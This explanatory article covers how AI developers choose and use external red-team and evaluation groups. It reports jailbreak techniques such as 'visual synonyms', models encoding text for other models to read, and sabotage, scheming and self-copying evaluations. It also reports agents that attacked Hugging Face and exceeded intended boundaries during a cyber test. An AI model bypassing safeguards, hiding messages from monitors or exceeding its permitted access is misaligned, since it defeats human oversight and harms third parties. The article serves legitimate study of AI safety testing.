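# External red-team groups for AI models: who is chosen, and how expertise, time and pay affect what they find

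## What an external red-team group is

An external red-team group is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tries, by arrangement, to make the developer's model behave harmfully or fail. The aim is to find flaws while the developer can still act on them. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers adopted it from them.

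*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, says that Google began working with a small set of independent outside groups that year. Google gave them access for several weeks to a December 2023 checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model. Some groups typed into a chat window, while others sent prompts in batches through an API, which lets one program query another. Google advised each group on scope, but the groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports.

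Google repeated this outline almost unchanged in its Gemini 1.5 report (2024) and in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro came from civil society and commercial organisations. Google chose them for their expertise, paid them for their time and gave them a preview version for some weeks, not the version it later put on general release.

### What the testers get and what they look for

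Google's groups had black-box access, meaning they could see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. In 2023 Google withheld the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the version from before safety training, and direct access to the training data.

The groups could, however, change some of the safeguards. Developers use these to guard against harmful use: they train the model to refuse certain requests, filter bad inputs and outputs, and monitor what users do. Testers using Gemini's API could turn some filters down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on because that is how ordinary users encounter the model. A harmful answer given with the filters off is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the finished product would have blocked that answer.

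Some tests also remove the model's refusals. A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure what it can do. OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason for lowering safeguards in some outside cyber tests, in a post about two incidents in which models had gone beyond the boundaries its testing partners intended.

Testers of dangerous knowledge usually want to know the uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as web search. A model can give an accurate and alarming answer and still provide almost no uplift. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts compared the model's answers with what they could have found on the internet alone. An outside group that tested the same model on chemical and biological risks found that it might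 save time for technically trained users, but that it was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training.

Google's programme covers three broad families of risk, along with a newer concern about autonomous systems that might covertly pursue goals of their own.

- **Societal risks** are harms to people and institutions, such as discrimination, manipulation, disinformation and damage to mental health. A tester might submit the same job application under two different names and compare the model's verdicts.
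- **Cyber risks** concern help with attacks on computer systems. A tester might hand the model a practice program with a planted bug and see whether it finds the bug.
- **CBRN risks** concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. A biologist might ask for a routine laboratory protocol and judge whether a beginner could follow it.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

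Outside experts do several kinds of work for AI developers, and only some of it is strictly red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three other kinds: independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject-matter experts. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, groups assessments by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra people. The two sets of categories correspond roughly as follows, though neither source makes this comparison.

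| Activity | What the outsiders do | Closest Forum term |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Attack a model or its safeguards to find inputs that make them fail | Adversarial testing (robustness) |
| Independent evaluation | Measure a capability or risk by their own methods and state a finding | Open-ended assessment (robustness) |
| Expert probing | Try tasks from their own field and rate how much the model helps | Supplementation |
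| Methodology review | Examine the developer's tests and recommend changes | Methodology review (confirmation) |
| Public bug bounty | Answer an open call to find flaws, for a prize | None |

The work can vary widely, as in OpenAI's examples. The independent evaluations of GPT-5 included a test by METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task a model can complete unaided, and a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both evaluators could vouch for their results.

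The methodology review concerned gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's staff retrained the models for harm to find out whether a malicious actor could make them dangerous in biology or cyber attack. Few outside groups have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others.

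Expert probing is the activity most easily confused with red teaming. Before launching GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and, separately, a novice. Because the model had no refusals to get around, the specialists were not testing a safeguard. Red teaming, as OpenAI uses the term, stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for later evaluations.

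A bug bounty differs from an external red-team group mainly in who takes part. The developer publishes a challenge, offers prizes and lets anyone compete, rather than picking a group and briefing it.

These boundaries are fairly new, even at OpenAI. A year earlier, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used the term "red teaming" for work in which scientists assessed how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. That work looks much like what OpenAI now calls expert probing. The paper also quoted a 2023 US executive order that defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Under the order's wording, adversarial methods are usual but not required, so most entries in the table above would count as red teaming.

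Google hardly distinguishes red teaming from other external testing. Its external programme combines structured evaluations, qualitative probing and unstructured red teaming, and it reports the results together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one outside group assembled experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics, who played malicious actors and tried to get a workable plan from the model, which is clearly red teaming. The researchers who covered societal risks ran structured evaluations of whether the model recognised harmful requests and how far it complied with them. Another group tested whether the model would deceive or scheme in pursuit of a goal, which OpenAI would probably classify as independent evaluation.

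Readers learn little from the statement "outside experts red-teamed the model" unless they also know which safeguards were active, whether the testers were trying to defeat them, and whether the exercise produced a list of failures or a measurement. A single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) proves that the safeguard can fail. A red team that finds nothing proves much less because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill, and even expert teams may miss a new method of attack. An evaluation produces a result that the same evaluator can compare with the next model's. Comparing results from different evaluators is harder because the field has no technical standards for designing such tests.

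### Why developers use outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and evaluations to detect it.

The second purpose is to stress-test existing safeguards. People testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using what they called visual synonyms, descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

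Outsiders also bring expertise that a developer's staff may lack, for instance in regional politics, law or medicine. Their independence should make the results more credible by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

Only this last purpose strictly requires outsiders. A large company can find a wide variety of testers among its own employees. Google used 164 employees from 65 offices in 24 countries to test Gemini Advanced, the chatbot built on Gemini Ultra, and it could presumably hire a virologist as well. In practice, though, internal teams leave gaps. When outside researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on democratic harms and radicalisation, Google had no internal evaluations that closely matched theirs.

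Independence is harder to secure, because the developer chooses the group, usually offers to pay it and often has a say over what it may publish. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. "Independent" therefore describes the choice of methods more reliably than the whole relationship with the developer, though these conditions do not make METR's findings wrong.

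### From DALL-E 2 to embedded assessors

OpenAI dates its external red teaming to the launch of DALL-E 2 in 2022. It had done only preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, its earlier text and code models. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI expanded the testing from images to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that a model might seek power or act autonomously. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in encodings such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode text so that another could read it. GPT-4 was also the first model for which OpenAI supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints.

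Google's programme started in the same year. The company chose groups with expertise in areas that included those named in the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, the US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in Britain.

By 2025 a handful of specialist organisations had become regular partners of AI developers. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI-safety non-profit, OpenAI named the government-run US and UK AI Safety Institutes and three independent laboratories: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Other developers have recruited from a wider range of groups. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance,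 which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). In an accompanying document, OpenAI asks assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. It also asks them to test safeguards with "grey box" access, which means testers have partial knowledge of a system's internal workings (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

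In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors", though little of their planned work is red teaming as OpenAI defined it a year earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, in effect reviewing its methodology. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

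Some researchers think the scheme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even if the critics are right, the embedded assessors will see more than a red-team group that has only a chat window and a few weeks.

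## How developers choose the groups

Before a developer can pick testers, it has to decide what it wants them to look for. OpenAI organises its red teaming into campaigns, each covering one model or one area of concern. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company usually starts by asking what it doesn't yet know about the model and which threats the testers should consider, then puts together a group to suit the answers. Next it decides which version of the model the group will use, writes instructions and provides an interface. After the testing, it sorts the results and turns some of them into repeatable tests.

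### Early results and threat models

Developers base their priorities on threat modelling, which means identifying, analysing and ranking the ways a system could cause harm. OpenAI's staff look at early test results, particularly where they expect the new model to be more capable than the last. They also consider earlier models' content-policy problems and how people will probably use the new model.

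An incident can change the ranking quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then built a new test for Astra, its next flagship model. It took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises involved in the incident and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether the model would use it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also designed a new evaluation of Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects.

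Google DeepMind took a more quantitative approach to the cyber risks of Gemini 3 Pro. Its researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two subject-matter experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

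Google used these figures to interpret its capability tests and judge its safeguards. They would also help developers choose testers, though Google doesn't describe using them that way. If finding a way in accounts for most of an attack's cost, a specialist in software flaws will learn more about the risk than a generalist who asks the model to write malware.

This method works less well where there is little history to study. For CBRN attacks, Google relied on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement, and it calls the resulting estimates highly uncertain. For harmful manipulation, it concentrated on the areas where its internal experts thought severe harm was most likely.

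Ideally, each area on the list then gets its own questions or starting hypotheses. Ahmad and colleagues give the general form as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", and their examples are more specific:

- In the natural sciences, where does the model change the speed, cost or expertise that a piece of work requires?
- Does the model show bias by race, religion or political affiliation, especially when it helps to decide who gets a job, a place in education or credit?
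- In medicine and law, is the model over-confident, and does it invent citations?
- In politics, how might it help a campaign to target voters?

Developers can largely identify the right tester from the question they want answered. Anyone can ask a model for a laboratory protocol, but someone with no laboratory experience can't tell whether the answer would save a week's work or fail at the second step. A question about credit needs a tester who knows how lenders make decisions, and someone whom lenders have wrongly turned down would also help.

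### From questions to people

OpenAI's priorities in choosing testers differed widely between two models it released in 2023. For GPT-4 it prioritized science, cybersecurity and autonomy, while for DALL-E 3 it was more interested in experience with misleading images, bias and how pictures represent people. A chemist could contribute a good deal to testing GPT-4 but probably very little to testing DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues add that the best mix may also vary by education, gender, age, location and language.

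Some areas may not need human testers. OpenAI chooses between people and an established benchmark based on how mature the benchmark is and how much the company trusts the results. It expects benchmarks to become more robust. If it is right, developers will increasingly use human testers only for areas that benchmarks cannot yet measure.

Testers will also need to know more, because they have to understand an answer well enough to judge how dangerous it is. On a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. An average virologist is poorly qualified to grade the model's answers on that material, and recruiting more average virologists wouldn't solve the problem.

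The interface also limits who can take part. Testing through an API suits people who can program, so a developer that offers only an API selects for technical skill, even if it doesn't mean to. Anyone can use a chat window, which is also closer to ordinary use. When legal or intellectual-property concerns make external testing impractical, the developer uses an internal team instead.

### Where the candidates come from

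Ahmad and colleagues list several sources of outside testers: individuals with expertise in a subject or in adversarial testing, academic groups, organisations that specialise in red teaming, and public challenges with prizes. OpenAI's most explicit statement about recruiting individuals is its Red Teaming Network call, which closed on 1 December 2023. The call set out criteria in a level of detail that developers seldom publish.

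OpenAI wanted the network to replace one-off selection before each major launch with a standing pool of trusted experts. It named 26 fields of interest, from chemistry, cybersecurity and steganography (the hiding of messages) to anthropology, child safety and linguistics. The criteria for members were:

- demonstrated expertise or experience in a field relevant to red teaming
- a passion for improving AI safety
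- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including traditionally under-represented groups
- diverse geographic representation
- fluency in more than one language
- technical ability, which was optional.

OpenAI did not require prior experience with AI. It told applicants that it most valued their willingness to take part and bring their own perspective. Membership didn't guarantee any work, because OpenAI would choose people to fit each project and would favour new perspectives in later campaigns. Some members might contribute as little as five hours in a year. OpenAI would pay members for their time and would usually ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

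It is hard to find red teamers who have both demonstrated expertise and no conflicts of interest, because experts tend to have careers in the field. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes outside their testing role. Early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. They say this problem needs to be addressed but don't propose a specific remedy. A strict ban on conflicts would presumably exclude many of the people best able to judge the model.

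An open call is also weak evidence of who did the testing. It describes the applicants a company hoped for, but the company could build a pool of several hundred people who meet every criterion and still repeatedly choose the same ten.

Google cited the expertise of the groups it chose to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it says it chose "specialist independent groups" for their "domain expertise and experience in conducting model evaluations". This difference in wording doesn't show that Google changed its practice, since it may have preferred experienced evaluators all along.

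In its call, OpenAI invited people who had never worked with AI, whereas Google's second criterion favours organisations that already test models professionally. An experienced evaluator needs less supervision and is less likely to mistake a quirk of the test for a property of the model. The criterion disadvantages groups such as a regional election monitor that has never run an evaluation, even though it may know exactly which rumours cause trouble in its own country.

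Developers can also draw on work that an industry body has arranged. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial measured whether language models, including an earlier Gemini model, helped novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and co-funded the trial.

### Vetting, and why the same names return

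Developers vet testers partly for security. A tester may discover a jailbreak that nobody else knows, and Ahmad and colleagues say that developers need to control such information, strictly restrict access and arrange responsible disclosure. They also recommend informed consent and mental-health support, because testers have to think like attackers and handle harmful material. In biology, the briefing can also be sensitive. OpenAI wrote detailed scenarios for Astra, each with a particular pathogen and type of attacker, and showed them only to selected third parties it trusted.

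All this gives developers a reason to return to groups they have already vetted, and the same names often recur in the published lists. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares the outside partners for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with those for three older OpenAI releases. UK AISI, its American counterpart and METR appear in all four lists, and Apollo Research appears in the three OpenAI lists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also includes METR and Apollo among the outside evaluators developers were using in mid-2025.

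Choosing the same group again is useful because a group that has tested several models can compare them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in simulations where the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. UK AISI later ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, so it had earlier results to compare with Astra's, which a new group would have lacked.

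A regular partner may miss the same things each time. OpenAI promised to favour new perspectives in later campaigns, which would guard against this, but the promise applied to individual members of its network. Such a promise is harder to keep with organisations when only a handful can run the tests a developer wants.

### Who tested recent models

OpenAI names five outside organisations in the Astra card: UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Gray Swan and Irregular. Gray Swan tests resistance to adversarial attacks, and Irregular is a security company that measures models' hacking ability.

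Anthropic discloses its external testing across several system cards. The *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, cites METR's testing of AI research ability. In an earlier card, Anthropic lists external alignment testing by UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs. In another, it lists red teaming with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, next to a virology trial, which suggests that CAISI worked on biological risk.

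xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is much less specific. The company gave an early snapshot of the model to third-party evaluators so that they could test its refusal policy, meaning its rules about which requests to turn down.

| Model | Outside group | Area |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Gray Swan | Prompt injection: malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads |
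| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Alignment; monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyber |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | METR | AI research and development |
| An earlier Claude model (Anthropic) | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs | Alignment |
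| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI, METR | Not broken down in VentureBeat's list |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 2025) | Unnamed | Areas include chemical and biological risk, and radiological and nuclear risk |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI, 2026) | Unnamed | Refusals |

The table isn't a complete record of who tested what, and some rows are older than others. Google has released several models since Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has a card for Gemini 4 Argon, its 2026 flagship.

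Alignment has the most testers. UK AISI and Apollo both looked for sabotage by Astra, using different simulations, so readers can partly check one group's results against the other's. OpenAI's account relies on one named organisation in each of biology, cyber and prompt injection. SecureBio was the only named group that tested the model on biology, so there was no second named group that might have exposed a flaw in its methods.

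Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI relies on internal evaluations in its sections on mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm, users under 18 and AI self-improvement. Anthropic cites METR on the last of these subjects. Outsiders may still have examined these areas for OpenAI, which also mentions an external jailbreak-testing programme and safety tests that include requests from human red-teaming.

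Still, five organisations concerned with attacks, weapons and misaligned models make a much narrower group than the network of anthropologists, linguists and child-safety experts that OpenAI sought in 2023. Given its rule about benchmarks, the company may now trust automated tests for harms that once needed human testers. The difference may also arise because outside experts on societal harms more often work as individuals, whom a system card is less likely to name.

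The number of people involved is harder to find than the names of organisations. OpenAI describes the work of the five organisations but doesn't say how many people any of them used. It does say that 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on biological threats, but they advised OpenAI on what to test, and OpenAI doesn't report that they tested Astra themselves.

### The developer sets the initial scope

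OpenAI's internal teams generally decide which areas to test first. Ahmad and colleagues say this is because those teams know the details of the model's development and see the first evaluation results before anyone else. Outsiders who have never used the model can't tell where it has improved.

If nobody puts an area on the list, nobody writes questions about it or looks for people who could answer them, and the campaign ends without findings on it. A reader of the system card may then wrongly assume that the area has no problems.

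OpenAI says external testers can help revise its list of areas to test by making the areas more specific or adding new ones. It also notes that red teamers should help shape its sample questions. In exploratory campaigns, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them follow their own ideas.

Testers can find problems outside their original brief when their instructions allow it. The best evidence comes from DALL-E 3, where open-ended testing found gaps in the handling of images likely to spread misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, and images of self-harm. The first was already a priority, and OpenAI knew about the second from earlier versions of DALL-E. Self-harm is the more persuasive example because it wasn't among the priorities that the white paper gives for DALL-E 3. This is only one case, and OpenAI selected it.

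Outsiders can also take part earlier, while the developer is still working out which risks to consider. The 25 experts at OpenAI's workshop helped it prepare for models that could assist an expert in creating a new pathogen, a level of capability that OpenAI concluded Astra had not reached. They helped identify the main bottlenecks for such an attacker, including coming up with the idea, designing the organism and doing the laboratory work, and helped choose evaluations for each. This answers the objection better than letting testers adjust a finished list, but OpenAI had still chosen the experts and decided beforehand that the subject would be biology.

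Google instead cites its testers' freedom to choose their methods. For Gemini 3 Pro, it also checked whether their results exposed any deficiencies in its risk-assessment process, and concluded that the results confirmed the process was effective. That conclusion is rather broad, because a group that specialises in nuclear risk may well find a mistake in Google's analysis of nuclear risk but is poorly placed to notice that Google has left out another kind of risk. Agreement between internal and external results is therefore reassuring mainly about the areas that both examined.

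Google says it continues to look for further areas of severe risk. It largely decides how much outsiders take part in that search, because under its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

xAI's brief for Grok 4.20, as the company describes it, was narrower still. Evaluators who test a refusal policy can find requests that the model should have turned down and didn't. They can't show that the policy covers the right requests unless xAI also invites them to question it.

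The scope problem is therefore most serious for risks that a developer hasn't thought of, which are also the ones outsiders should be best at finding. Open-ended campaigns partly fix it. Ahmad and colleagues concede that more is necessary, and call for "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks" alongside red teaming.

### Testers without names

If readers know which group tested a model, they can look up the group's earlier work, funding and other clients. Otherwise, they have to rely on the developer's claim that the group was independent and competent.

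Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a public dispute on this point. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google declined on 9 April 2025 to tell *Fortune* whether UK AISI had taken part in testing. The model card it published a week later didn't mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them.

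PauseAI is not a neutral observer, but a group of British lawmakers made much the same complaint. Their letter, reported in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), criticised Google for publishing a "minimal" model card with no substantive detail about external evaluations and for refusing to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google replied in August that it stood by its testing and reporting, which it described as transparent, and was meeting its public commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

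The statement settled the question about UK AISI, more than four months after *Fortune* had first asked. It left the other testers anonymous.

Google's reporting on Gemini 3 Pro was better in some respects. Google summarised what outside testers had found on chemical and biological risks and, separately, on radiological and nuclear ones. But it attributed both sets of findings to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell from those passages whether one organisation or several did the work. Thezvi, a newsletter about AI, credits Google with publishing safety results at launch this time, but asks why it didn't name the testing institutions. According to the AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, Google also says that external raters help to red-team the Gemini app but doesn't identify them.

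Developers may have good reasons not to name their red-teamers. A biologist who has spent a month asking a model about weapons might not want that published, and OpenAI doesn't name the 25 experts in its account of the workshop. Organisations that sell or publish evaluations have less need of anonymity. Developers can also name a group without revealing dangerous information. OpenAI names Irregular as the group that used Astra to attack browsers, phones and cloud databases, while the details of the flaws go through responsible disclosure to the people who can fix them.

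Naming testers also lets readers compare a developer's summary with the testers' own account. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's work on Astra can read how Souly and colleagues built their simulations and decide whether to trust the method. Readers can't do this for Grok 4.20 because xAI hasn't named its evaluators.

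## What universities, civil society groups and companies each contribute

Developers that don't name their testers often still say what kind of organisation the testers come from, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is useful to know because a tester's employer affects how much time they have, what they hope to gain and whom they can tell about a flaw.

Some of the best evidence on these differences comes from *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Most of the interviews date from 2023, so they are a better guide to testers' motives than to current methods.

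The interviewees wanted three kinds of expertise in a red team: knowledge of how AI models are built and how they fail, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and first-hand knowledge of what particular social groups find harmful. Companies generally contribute the first, universities the second and civil society groups the third, but there are many exceptions.

### Universities

One exception is Roxana, an academic with expertise in both medicine and machine learning. She told Singh and colleagues that many papers test medical models on question banks for the US licensing exam, which don't reflect how doctors practise, and that some computer vision papers used tasks that were of no use to the field. A good academic tester can therefore judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, as well as judging individual answers.

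Several companies had hired another academic, Emma, as a red-teamer. She thought both sides benefited, because she could examine a subject in more depth than anyone otherwise might, and what she learned from each model helped her test the next. She also said she didn't need the money, unlike people who make a living from such temporary work. An academic salary lets a tester follow a line of questions that may lead nowhere. But academics still have to teach, and a developer that offers a few weeks of access is unlikely to wait for the end of term.

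Academics also need to publish, which is awkward when the work is confidential and the launch is close. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected evaluations of AI models from July to October 2025, released the paper in November and presented it at a conference in 2026. That is quick by academic standards, but a developer deciding whether to launch a model in August could not have used it.

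Security is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessors to show they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. This is presumably harder for a university department with shared computers and visiting students than for a firm that does such work every month.

Universities are good at studying societal harms in the open, after release. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Third parties averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers searched for peer-reviewed papers on each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail. The scores also don't measure the quality of the tests.

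Academics are likely to miss harms they can't measure from outside. Third parties published almost nothing on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, because only the developer has the records. Environmental impact is also hard to estimate, because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are.

### Civil society groups

Campaigners, charities and community organisations know people whom the model may harm, which can lead them to ask questthat a professional tester wouldn't think of. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. At an event in Tulsa's Greenwood district, a model couldn't answer questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that was flooded to create a reservoir. A tester has to have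 heard of Oscarville to find the second failure, though neither failure is dangerous in itself.

Civil society groups usually want to protect the people they work with, and sometimes to collect evidence for a wider campaign. Asma, an expert in human rights, told Singh and colleagues that she used red teaming in her impact assessments, where it helped her argue that a system might affect freedom of expression or fair conditions at work. Caroline, who works on online gender-based violence, said that people in her field are often asked to test AI systems.

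Few such groups can afford engineers to run thousands of prompts, so they depend on the interface and guidance they get. The DEF CON organisers gave participants a list of 21 categories of harm. This helps beginners get started, but one industry practitioner warned that people given a list tend to produce more examples of what is already on it. A participant at the Greenwood event thought the material was much too advanced for the people in the room.

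Giving an exercise a narrower subject may help. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public red-teaming exercises, ran one on scientific disinformation with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. But most civil society groups will miss attacks that require hacking skills or knowledge of weapons. They may also miss harms to people no group represents.

### The worry about legitimacy

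Some red-team participants worry that the work helps the developer more than the public. A developer can tell regulators and customers that civil society has tested its model. But the testers usually see the model only after the developer has built it, so they can criticize its answers but have no say in what it is for. The developer then decides what to fix and seldom tells the testers what it decided.

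Singh and colleagues found support for each part of this argument. They describe public red teaming as a sign of unequal power because it limits the public to evaluating finished systems. David, a contract red-teamer, heard that his prompts might be used to update the safety filters. He thought the content policy might change too, but he never learned whether either had changed. Zuri, a student at DEF CON, saw benefits in the event but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen.

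*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red-teaming events, distinguishes between instrumental and deliberative feedback. Roughly, instrumental feedback helps a developer improve its product, and deliberative feedback lets the public debate what the product should be allowed to do. A developer may act on every prompt it receives without giving the public a chance to have that debate.

But a group that refuses to take part probably won't stop the launch, and the developer will know less about the people the group represents. Participants can also benefit. Amari, another student at DEF CON, wanted far more people from the Black community to attend such events and thought the system would become safer as more people tested it. Asma could use her findings in her own work whether or not the company fixed the problems.

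The objection is therefore much stronger for confidential testing than for public exercises, after which participants can say what they saw and whether anything changed. Google's use of unnamed testers is a particularly bad case, because the company gets any credibility that comes from involving "civil society" without having to say which groups it means. A group worried about this could insist that the developer name it and let it comment publicly.

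### Companies

Companies supply much of the equipment. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight developers lists several firms that tested GPT-5. Pattern Labs simulated attacks on networks and tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. Gray Swan used its Arena platform to test prompt injection and jailbreaks related to biological weapons. This work requires practice networks, software that can send and score large numbers of prompts, and staff available at short notice. A firm can spread these costs over many clients, whereas a university laboratory or a charity might have to build everything for a single project.

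A company wants its fee and usually the next contract, which may make it reluctant to deliver unwelcome news. Working for a client also affects what the company counts as a finding. A security professional quoted by Singh and colleagues said that a red team's job is "to improve the security of the client". A leak of the client's data clearly matters to that job, but the harassment of someone who has never used the model matters only if the client has asked about it.

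Commercial tools may have a similar bias. Oguine and Badillo-Urquiola (2026), who interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, say that most existing work emphasises technical benchmarks and attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a harmful result. Success rates are a sensible measure of jailbreaks but a poor measure of stereotyping, because people disagree about which answers to count. Singh and colleagues note that language models used to do the counting may associate words such as "Black" or "Muslim" with negative terms, and so flag harmless answers or pass harmful ones.

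Hiring a company doesn't guarantee skilled testers either. Zhì, an interviewee who wanted testing expertise to be more respected, complained that contractors for large AI developers recruited people with no relevant training. When Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a model, some increased their earnings by reusing a template. They asked for an insulting term for one group after another, changing the first letter each time. The company got many attacks but probably learned little from most of them.

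Microsoft's AI Red Team was the only outside tester of GPT-5 on OpenAI's list whose stated scope included psychosocial harms, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Its testers may have done excellent work, but it is strange that the list names no organisation with a smaller stake in OpenAI for these harms.

### Specialist evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio share features with universities, companies and civil society groups. They publish research like universities, work to developers' deadlines like contractors, and concentrate on risks to the public as a campaign group might. For GPT-5, METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, commit sabotage, or copy itself and keep running without permission. SecureBio combined its biology tests with manual red teaming.

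Companies' main strength, which developers value, is that they can do the same kind of test repeatedly without fitting it around teaching. The Google DeepMind post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that tested Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3. This identifies some of the testers that Google didn't name in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report, but not what each one tested.

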